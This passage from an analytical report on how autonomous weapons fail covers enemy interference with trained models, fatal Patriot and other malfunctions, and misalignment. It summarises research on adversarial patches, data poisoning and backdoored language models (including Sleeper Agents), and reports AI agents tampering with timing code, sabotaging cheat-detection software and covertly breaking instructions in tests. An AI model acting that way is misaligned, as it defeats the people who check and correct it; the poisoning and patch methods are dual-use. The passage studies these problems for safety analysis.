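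The remaining explanation is that armies at war usually have easier ways to stop a weapon. Stuxnet took years and damaged perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz. In June 2025 American bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on Natanz and a second Iranian enrichment site in one night. America's top general said that all 14 worked as intended, a statement DOT&E repeats. The security company Mandiant found that Russian military hackers caused a power cut in Ukraine on October 10, 2022, the same day that Russia hit the country's grid with a mass missile attack. The missiles did far more damage, and using them required no knowledge of the grid's software.

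This explanation is strongest for open war. Most of the attacks on machinery in the table happened where bombing would have started or widened a war, and a break-in was attractive because the attacker could deny it. The explanation also assumes that the attacker only wants to stop the weapon. Bombing the hangar would not help someone who wanted a drone to hit its own side, or a crowd, while everyone blamed a software fault.

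## Interference with the trained model

An enemy can attack both piloted and autonomous weapons through their radio links, navigation receivers, suppliers and control networks. If a weapon recognises targets by itself, the enemy can also attack its trained model, either by misleading the model without entering the weapon's computers or by corrupting its training long before launch. Researchers have done both in experiments, but there is little evidence from real wars, and most of it concerns Russian trucks painted with stripes.

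### From training examples to a decision

To build a target-recognition model, engineers collect images and label each with what it contains, such as "tank" or "tractor". The model uses millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to convert an image into a score for each label. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times. Nobody chooses which features of a tank the model relies on. It uses whatever separated tanks from tractors in the training images, which could be the gun barrel or mud in the picture.

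In *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly describe how a drone's software combines camera, infrared and radar data into a probability score for each possible target, and locks on when the score passes a preset threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the drone would attack an object that scores 0.85 and ignore one that scores 0.75. If the threshold were lower, the drone would miss fewer tanks but attack more tractors, mistaking them for tanks.

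The score depends on how closely an object resembles the training images, so it can be badly wrong for anything unlike them, such as the images of static in the experiment Scharre cites. An enemy who wants a different decision can change the object in front of the camera, the training examples, or the model's parameters.

### Patterns that hide a car

Changing the object being detected takes the least access, because the attacker only has to put something on or near his own vehicle. Knowing how the model works still helps a great deal, since a computer can then search for the pattern that lowers the detection score most.

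Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns outdoors that a program had designed to make a car-detection model less confident that a car was present. They placed the patterns on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around the cars, and filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They compared the model's average confidence with and without the patterns.

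On a side street, patterns on the roof cut the model's confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal. In a car park the results varied more, from 21% to 75%. In computer simulations, patterns on the ground had worked best, cutting confidence to as little as 14% of normal, but outdoors they cut it only to between 43% and 75%.

The effect on a weapon would depend on its attack threshold. Suppose a model normally scores a car at 0.9 and the weapon attacks at 0.5 or above. If the score falls to 34% of normal, it is about 0.3, and the weapon does not attack. If it falls only to 75%, it is still nearly 0.7, and the weapon attacks.

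Woo and Lee also tried random patterns in their simulations. The model scored 56% on a standard measure of detection accuracy with unaltered images, 20% with random patterns on the roofs and 6% with designed ones. By this measure, most of the drop came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the design. The design mattered more for the model's confidence, which fell by 73% with designed patterns and 29% with random ones.

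The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the model, which was old and used only an ordinary camera. Fooling a secret model with a thermal camera would be harder, and a drone approaching from the side would see little of a vehicle's roof. The patterns were also designed to hide cars, not to make one object look like another. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a disguise could protect a tank than that it could cause a weapon to attack a bus.

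After an attack of this kind, the defender would find the model's parameters unchanged, and the model would still pass all its earlier tests. But if the drone had saved or transmitted its images, an analyst could see in them an oddly patterned vehicle that the model had missed.

### Decoys, tyres and striped trucks

Most of the ways armies deceive enemy observers have nothing to do with machine learning. In a US Army exercise in August, the opposing force set out inflatable vehicles to distract the 173rd Airborne Brigade's reconnaissance drones, DroneXL (2026) reports. A model that labels a good inflatable tank "tank" is working as intended, and a person might well label the same picture the same way. Such a decoy is no more an attack on AI than branches laid over a gun. A pattern like Woo and Lee's is different because a person can still see the car.

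The Russian military trucks painted in black and white stripes, which began to appear in photographs in late May 2026, are harder to classify. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, reports that a Russian blogger described the paint as a defence against the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses AI-assisted targeting in the last part of its flight. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that experts also thought the patterns were probably meant for computer vision and not for human observers. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint of the First World War, but that paint was meant for people. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* explains that it made a ship's course and speed harder to judge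 through a periscope.

Todd Humphreys, whose team sent false navigation signals to a drone in New Mexico in 2012, explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images developers used to train the model. He thinks any one pattern would work only briefly, because the developers could retrain the model on thousands of images of painted trucks, after which the Russians could change the paint. Nothing published indicates that the Russians designed the stripes against a particular model. They may be relying on unfamiliarity alone, which the results with random patterns suggest could be fairly effective.

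It is not clear that the stripes have saved any trucks. One of the Russian bloggers who reported them doubted that they would affect modern algorithms. A Ukrainian officer quoted by United24 Media said they would not stop his side from burning the trucks, though this is only one side's claim. Paint does little to hide a warm engine from a thermal camera. Many Ukrainian drones also rely on a pilot to recognise the target, and a pilot can easily recognise a striped truck. According to Wilson and Donnelly, the pilot draws a box around the target on the screen, and the software then follows it and completes the attack.

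Retraining could be more dangerous for civilians than the paint. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. No such error has been reported. If one occurred, it would result from the developers' own training, done in response to the enemy's disguise.

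Russia's use of tyres on parked bombers, first seen in 2023, is a weaker example. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* cites Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirming that the tyres were meant to confuse incoming weapons. An image-matching weapon compares its camera's view with a stored picture, which does not necessarily involve a trained model. Moore's remark also supports only the purpose of the tyres and does not show that any missile missed because of them.

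### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from by adding or altering some of them, without needing access to the finished weapon. This is easiest when developers gather data from the public web, as they do for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An army can make poisoning harder by collecting much of its own target imagery, but an enemy may still gain access through contractors or outside data sets.

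The largest published experiments on poisoning during a language model's initial training are reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish, which is harmless in itself, because they could measure it without training the models further.

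The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models in the experiment, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. If a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, adding clean data does not protect a model, and a bigger data set gives an attacker more places to put them.

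The experiments do not support applying the number 250 to drones, because they did not include a target-recognition model. Such a model learns from images, usually far fewer than the number of documents used to train a language model. A more complicated planted behaviour might also take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish would survive the further training that companies give a language model before releasing it. In a related experiment, where the planted behaviour was switching from English to German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

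Crude poisoning, such as giving many images the wrong label, would probably lower a model's accuracy in tests, so its developers might notice. They could also search the training data, with the advantage that the attacker must commit to his examples before they look. Searching may not be enough, however, since Souly and colleagues cite a technique that teaches a model a chosen response without including that response in the training data.

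### Backdoors

Poisoning that affects a model only under a condition the attacker has chosen creates a backdoor, which is much harder to notice. An attacker can plant one through the training data, as in the gibberish experiment, or by altering the training process or the finished parameters. The last two methods require either a dishonest supplier or the kind of access that the intruders at Quantum Systems had.

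Researchers described backdoors in trained models as early as 2017. Souly and colleagues also tested a more worrying backdoor than one that produces gibberish. They gave Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, extra training so that it would refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The backdoor's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger phrase, the model still refused harmful requests, even those that ended in a similar phrase, and it did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned version.

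A backdoored model performs well when a defender tests it in the usual way. In a weapon, the trigger might be something visible, and the first sign of the backdoor might be a strike that nobody can explain, or a target that a whole fleet ignores.

### DARPA's tests and the record on fielded weapons

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has a programme called SABER to find out how much of this interference would work outside a laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that most demonstrations so far have taken place in lab conditions, where researchers control the data. SABER is building a team of testers to play the enemy and attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

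The design of DARPA's SABER programme addresses some of the weaknesses of experiments like Woo and Lee's. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, the drone has colour and thermal cameras, and the testers have to consider effects on several sensors. The testers will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so DARPA can see how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for four months of preparation, then nine months with four exercises. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract under the programme in February.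 DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

DARPA's *SABER* describes poisoning, deceptive patterns and similar attacks as "theoretical" and says they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The programme's manager presented this wording to possible contractors in March 2025, and it may be older. DARPA was making the case for studying these attacks, so it had little reason to leave out a public example, though it could not have mentioned a secret one.

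The striped trucks appeared more than a year later and are the closest thing to a wartime case, but their effect is unproven. Wilson and Donnelly write that adversaries now place deceptive patterns on military equipment, but they cite research rather than an incident. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a poisoned or backdoored model in a fielded weapon. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that this hasn't happened than it would be for jamming, which other receivers nearby can detect. An army whose drones kept ignoring one kind of vehicle would probably blame the model's accuracy before it suspected enemy interference.

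### When an enemy plants the aim

A backdoored model is both compromised and misaligned, because an enemy has given it an aim that its makers did not intend.

Suppose a drone never attacks vehicles with a white square on the roof. An enemy may have added images to the training data that taught its model to spare them. Or the army's own vehicles may all have carried white squares in the training images, so the model learned to treat the square as a sign of a friendly vehicle. The drone would behave the same way in both cases, and the model's parameters might look much alike. Someone with only the finished model could discover the behavior but might be unable to tell whether anyone had intended it.

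Tests for compromise and tests for misalignment both look for conditions under which the model stops doing what its owner wants. Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one of every million images, a test on 10,000 random images has only about a 1% chance of including it. More testing helps find an accidental flaw if the condition that triggers it sometimes occurs in ordinary images. It helps much less with a planted flaw, because the enemy can choose a trigger that testers would almost never include.

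In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a deceptive aim that a language model had already acquired. They had no natural example, so they planted a backdoor. Their models wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and in one test the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Planted backdoors are useful for testing detection methods because researchers know what a good method should find. The same method may still do worse on an aim that arose by accident, which need not have a single trigger.

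Finding out who caused the behaviour requires evidence from outside the model, such as records of where each training image came from and who could change it. Comparing the installed parameters with the maker's approved copy would reveal whether they were replaced after approval, but not whether the training data introduced a backdoor, because the approved copy would contain it too.

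## Failures with no attacker

Weapons have killed people by malfunctioning. They have also killed people by correctly following rules that did not suit the situation, which is called specification failure. No published case describes a death from misalignment. The evidence for that danger comes from laboratories and from AI systems that are not weapons.

Few of the weapons in the fatal cases were fully autonomous, since most had a crew that fired them or could have stopped them. These cases are still the best available guide to how autonomous weapons fail, because autonomous weapons use similar sensors, software and classification rules and have less supervision. Investigators seldom found a single cause, so some cases belong to more than one class.

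### Malfunctions

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, a radar-guided air defense system, failed to intercept it. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the Patriot's software, according to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using a binary approximation of 0.1 that was slightly too small. Each tenth of a second added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours without a restart, the total was:

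100 hours × 36,000 tenths of a second per hour × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not expect soldiers to run the system for so long and gave the correction low priority. It reached Dhahran the day after the attack. This was a malfunction, though the harm came from a weapon failing to stop an attack.

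The cause of a 2007 accident in South Africa is less clear. During an exercise at Lohatlha that October, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded more than ten others. It apparently jammed and then fired uncontrollably. Early press reports suggested that the computer that could aim the gun was at fault, but the defence minister later blamed a mechanical failure. If he was right, the same accident could have happened with a much older kind of gun, and we can learn little about autonomy from it.

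In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unarmed robotic helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland. It was programmed to return to base by itself if this happened, but because of what the Navy called a software issue, it flew about 37 kilometres and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before the operators regained control from another ground station. Returning to base was a sensible response to a lost link, but it depended on software that could also fail.

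The US Navy's drone boats had several accidents during tests in 2025, none of them fatal. On June 23, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* attributes this to an inadvertent human command, while the AI Incident Database (2026) also lists software failures and poor communication between the boat's own systems and separate autonomy software. Reuters reported that the following month a boat stalled off California, and another hit it and ran over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The stall looks like a malfunction, but the reason the second boat did not avoid the first has not been made public.

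In another naval exercise, boats running Anduril's autonomy software failed, and crews spent the night towing them in. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said the exercise had been safe.

### The British Tornado

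The best documented specification failure also involved Patriots. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they were used to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire them in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Early on March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

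The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for such a missile were "very broad". Programmers had based them on the many models available worldwide rather than on those Iraq might use. A jet descending towards its base met these criteria, so the computer misidentified it as a missile even though it applied its rules correctly.

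Other safeguards failed. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query to identify them as friendly. The Tornado's did not answer, most likely because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the missile battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and had little information about aircraft in the wider area. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired by itself.

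The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, and that the Tornado's failed identification equipment had led to the mistake. The British explanation is more complete because it includes the criteria for classifying a target as a missile. A working reply would have saved the aircraft, but a silent aircraft fit those criteria only because they were so loose.

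### The American F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. On April 2 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The fullest explanation is in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, led the Army's study of Patriot operators after the shootdowns. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each attack, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired.

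On April 2 the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that Patriot radars close together could interfere with each other when following the same aircraft and produce such "ghost tracks". An officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile at the expected location, but it found White's aircraft.

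Central Command gave a different account. It found that operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The published summary did not explain how they confused a plane with something much faster, but Hawley's version does. The two accounts may describe the same order, since bringing the launchers to ready had the same effect as an order to fire. If so, the software attacked while the officer in charge thought there was still a decision to make. That would make White's death one of the closest documented precedents for a fatal error by an autonomous weapon.

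The operators became more confident because their reports agreed. But if the radars were causing each other's ghost tracks, the agreement was no evidence that the tracks were real, and a second battery with the same software was a poor check on the first.

The false track was a malfunction, because the radar system was meant to track real objects. The launch was a specification failure, because automatic mode worked as its designers intended but did not do what the officer wanted. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved, and Central Command decided against disciplining anyone.

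### Why the Patriots ran automatically

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance and identified three shortfalls. The identification system had worked very poorly, as in many exercises before the war. Air defence systems did not share enough information with each other, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were in.

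Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft, an error rate of roughly 0.005% per sortie. But there were so few real targets that these two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements Hawley counts. The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because the Patriots engaged all nine missiles and none caused any damage. It recommended giving operators more control.

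The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit. Hawley found in early studies that the mode was unsuitable for the crowded airspace where Patriots operate, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. After Patriots used it against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. Hawley warned about this kind of overconfidence in a 1992 paper. Years later, a technical specialist from the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

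Analysts disagree somewhat about whether better development could have prevented the deaths. Hawley regards such shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, fast-moving systems will eventually produce. Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought its software. Contractors designed the system first and soldiers tested it late, when changing the basic design was expensive. Earlier tests had found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or taught crews about it.

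Ding has the better argument about the Tornado, because a known and uncorrected weakness is hard to call inevitable. The ghost tracks fit Perrow's idea better, as Ding acknowledges, but even in that case a clearer display of the batteries' mode might have stopped the launch.

Ding makes a similar argument about the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew fired after several of them reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing. One reconstruction is that the ship's computer had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Another is that the crew misread the decreasing distance to the airliner as decreasing altitude. If the first is right, the software worked as designed but did not alert the people who relied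 on the number. People decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack, though it was by far the deadliest of these accidents.

### A Russian drone at a gas station

Most 2026 accounts of a Russian drone choosing its own target and killing civilians trace back to one New York Times article, Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. On July 6, a small Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that its software then chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks.

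The story has already changed slightly in retelling. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) says the drone struck the gas station and does not mention the wall.

The evidence is better than for most claims of this kind. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article, reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. Investigators found a camera and a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted files, but no antennas. According to the Ukrainians, the files included terrain images for navigation and code showing that the drone had learned to recognise targets such as propane tanks. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could also lack antennas, so the code is the most important evidence, and only the Ukrainian side has described it. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones,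 and Nvidia confirmed the model. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

If the account is right, the drone probably counts as an autonomous weapon, although its operators had narrowed its choice to one site. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming such drones at pumps and tanks at gas stations, so its programmers apparently wanted it to attack a civilian site. The drone therefore does not appear to have been misaligned. Its only visible failure was hitting the wall, which may have been a malfunction or the limit of what a cheap drone can avoid, and it might have killed the same people if it had worked perfectly.

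### Three ways a trained model can go wrong

Researchers distinguish several ways a learned system can do something its makers did not want. The following three are the most relevant to weapons.

In *reward hacking*, a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This is a specification failure. It becomes misalignment if the system learns to seek high scores for their own sake and does so in other tasks.

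In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right but the system learns a different aim that earned the same reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a game character to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the character often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

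In *deceptive alignment*, a system with an unwanted aim behaves well during training or testing so that it can pursue that aim later. For example, a trading program that favours risky bets might trade cautiously throughout its trial because it has learned that testers reject risky programs. Nobody has published a confirmed case of a deployed system that acquired such an aim naturally and hid it in this way.

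Colijn and Podar argue that autonomous weapons inherit these problems from machine learning. To be as precise as its supporters promise, a weapon must sort people and objects into categories, which requires a trained model. Because such models are opaque, testers cannot know everything they ought to measure. The model also becomes less accurate as a war changes, for example when soldiers get new uniforms. They conclude that the testing and human oversight in the draft text before UN negotiators cannot guarantee control, and that states should regulate the classification algorithm itself, not only the weapon's results.

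The argument is sound up to the point about changing conditions, which Russia's striped trucks illustrate well. It then moves too quickly from models that label images to systems that have aims and act on them. In the paper's example of deceptive alignment, a surveillance system reports false targets so that nobody will shut it down for poor performance. The system would have to know that it could be shut down and choose its reports to prevent that. In another example, a weapon learns during a war to attack bridges and power plants. It could not acquire that preference in the field if its model stayed fixed after approval. Both examples are invented, as are the paper's other weapons scenarios.

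The best-known story of a misaligned weapon is invented too, though it clearly illustrates reward hacking. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator forbade some attacks, it killed the operator, and when its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said he had misspoken. He said he had been describing a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, but he still considered the outcome plausible.

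### What AI agents have done in tests

There is much better evidence of misaligned behaviour in general AI agents, which use language models to plan and carry out tasks on a computer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. For example, when asked to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with the code that measured the time. In a broader set of tasks, it cheated in under 1% of attempts. METR thought the difference was partly because the model could see how the scoring worked in the first set. When METR asked o3 whether a user would want such behaviour, it answered no, so it had not simply misunderstood the task.

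A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. It learned to cheat and also began to do harmful things that the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly did not develop the other harmful behaviour.

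Evidence on deception is harder to interpret. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that o3 secretly broke instructions or withheld information in 13% of tests designed to provoke this. Special training cut the figure to 0.4%. It also made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may have occurred because the model recognised the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Agents have also caused trouble outside tests, including a 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

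The 2025 experiments show that training can produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often a particular weapon would misbehave, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and the percentages depend heavily on the tasks the researchers chose.

### Do these results apply to weapons?

A drone that only recognises targets can fail in a way that closely resembles goal misgeneralisation. For example, its image-recognition model might pick out tanks by the mud around them. There is good evidence of such shortcuts outside the military. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on images from other hospitals. The models could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, which helped them predict pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals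 than at others.

Reward hacking carries over less well to recognition models. During training, a model can exploit a badly designed reward, for instance by reporting too many targets if the reward does not penalise false alarms. After training, it only converts images into scores and does not look for new ways to increase a reward, so it could not decide to attack its operator's radio mast.

Deceptive alignment hardly applies to a model that receives one image at a time and returns a label, because such a model has no apparent way to work out that it is being tested or to plan for what happens after the test. An enemy can plant behaviour that looks similar, but that is deception by the enemy rather than by the model.

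A weapon directed by a language model would be different, since its planner could be much like the agents in the experiments. Such systems have begun to appear. In February 2026, Wired described a demonstration by the American company Scout AI in which a language model directed a ground vehicle and drones that found a truck and blew it up. A person had told the system which truck to destroy.

All three problems are possible in such a planner. If its training rewarded it for each target it reported destroyed, it might learn to report false successes, much as o3 tampered with its timer. It might also learn to classify doubtful objects as targets, which would be far more dangerous. Other software could limit the harm by checking each order before a drone carried it out, and a model with a narrow military task might have less opportunity to cheat than one with full control of a computer.

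Nobody appears to have published a test of a weapon's planner for this behaviour. An army could run one in simulation by giving the planner a mission with a deliberate flaw in its scoring. If the planner exploited the flaw, the army would have a clear warning. A clean result would be harder to trust if the planner could detect the simulation.

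## How often each kind of failure happens

No armed force publishes a full count of its weapon failures, and few publish how often they use each weapon. Calculating a failure rate requires both numbers, so for most kinds of failure the public record allows only a list of cases and a rough judgement of how common they are.

The table sorts the attacks described so far by outcome and the other incidents by cause. A case counts as confirmed only if the weapon's owner acknowledged what happened and why, or an official investigation established both. The next column combines claims by one side with cases in which the accounts conflict. The table leaves out pagers, power stations and other things that are neither weapons nor part of the equipment and software behind them. It also leaves out the malware at Creech, which had no known effect on the drones, and the drone at the Zaporizhzhia gas station,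 which apparently attacked what its programmers intended.

| Kind of failure | Confirmed | Claimed by one side, or disputed | Denominator | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | Predator video, 2008–2009 | Fenix, 2025–2026 | None | High that it happens; none about how often |
| Denial | Routine jamming in Ukraine, with no count of cases; Starlink block, 2026 | Scattered strikes on Kyiv, December 2026 | None for jamming alone | High that it is common |
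| Redirection | None in war; one test, White Sands, 2012 | RQ-170, 2011; Odesa, 2025; Baltic strays, 2026 | Thousands of drones, for the Baltic strays only | Fairly high that it happens; low about how often |
| Disabling | "1001" servers, 2025; Quantum Systems, 2026 | North Korean missile tests; Iranian launch computers, 2019; drone software servers, 2024; Gaskar, 2025; goggles and cable reels; captured Ukrainian drones, 2025; Ladakh drones | None | High that it happens; low about how often |
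| Takeover | None in war; several in American tests, 2012–2017 | Khmeimim, 2018; Kashmir, 2024 | None | Moderate that it is rare |
| Malfunction | Dhahran, 1991; Fire Scout, 2010 | Lohatlha, 2007; drone boats, 2025 | None | High that it is common; low about how often it kills |
| Specification failure | Tornado, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988; F/A-18, 2003 | About 41,000 sorties or 11 engagements, for the Patriots in 2003 | Moderate for that war; low for any other |
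| Misalignment | None in a weapon | None | None | Low |

The number of named cases is a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. Jamming is probably by far the most common kind of attack, but few cases are named because it happens too often for anyone to report each one. Misalignment has no named cases, partly because few armies use weapons whose software makes its own plans, and partly because a misaligned recognition model would look much like an inaccurate one.

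Ukraine's wartime totals for neutralised Russian drones do not show how many were jammed. The Ministry of Defence said its forces had neutralised more than 260,000 between January and August 11, while the General Staff separately claimed 1,835 of one category in a single day. UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) warns that the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different reporting systems.

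When a failure rate can be calculated, the choice of denominator can affect it more than the number of failures does, as it did for Patriot missile systems in 2003.

### A rate for the Baltic strays

The Baltic incidents allow a rough estimate of how often long-range drones end up in the wrong country. In early December, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times since March, on 12 separate days (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Six drones fell on Estonian territory, and most of the 39 incursions lasted only minutes. Over the same period, Ukraine used thousands of drones against targets in parts of Russia near Estonia.

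"Thousands" might mean anything from 2,000 to 10,000. For Estonia alone, that gives:

39 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.4%, and 39 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 2%

Russian figures make this range plausible. Alexander Drozdenko, the governor of the Leningrad region, which contains the ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga, regularly announces how many drones Russian forces have shot down there. He claimed 343 for the first three months of the year, according to TASS's *Over 300 enemy UAVs shot down over Leningrad Region* (2026). Later reports give 144 for an attack in early June (Xinhua's *Russia's Leningrad region repels massive drone attack* (2026)), 135 on October 18 and 81 on November 9 (Inyutin (2026), in *Дрозденко сообщил о ликвидации 81 беспилотника ВСУ в Ленобласти*), and a record 151 on November 11 (Life.ru's *Рекорд по сбитым беспилотникам* (2026)). These add up to about 850 and leave out most of the year's attacks, so 2,000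 seems a safe minimum unless the governor exaggerates greatly. The upper figure of 10,000 looks high for one part of the country, since it would be about a quarter of the 39,000 Ukrainian long-range drones that Russia claims to have shot down this year over all of its territory and occupied Crimea (Euromaidan Press' *Russian MoD claims it shot down nearly 40,000 Ukrainian long-range drones* (2026)).

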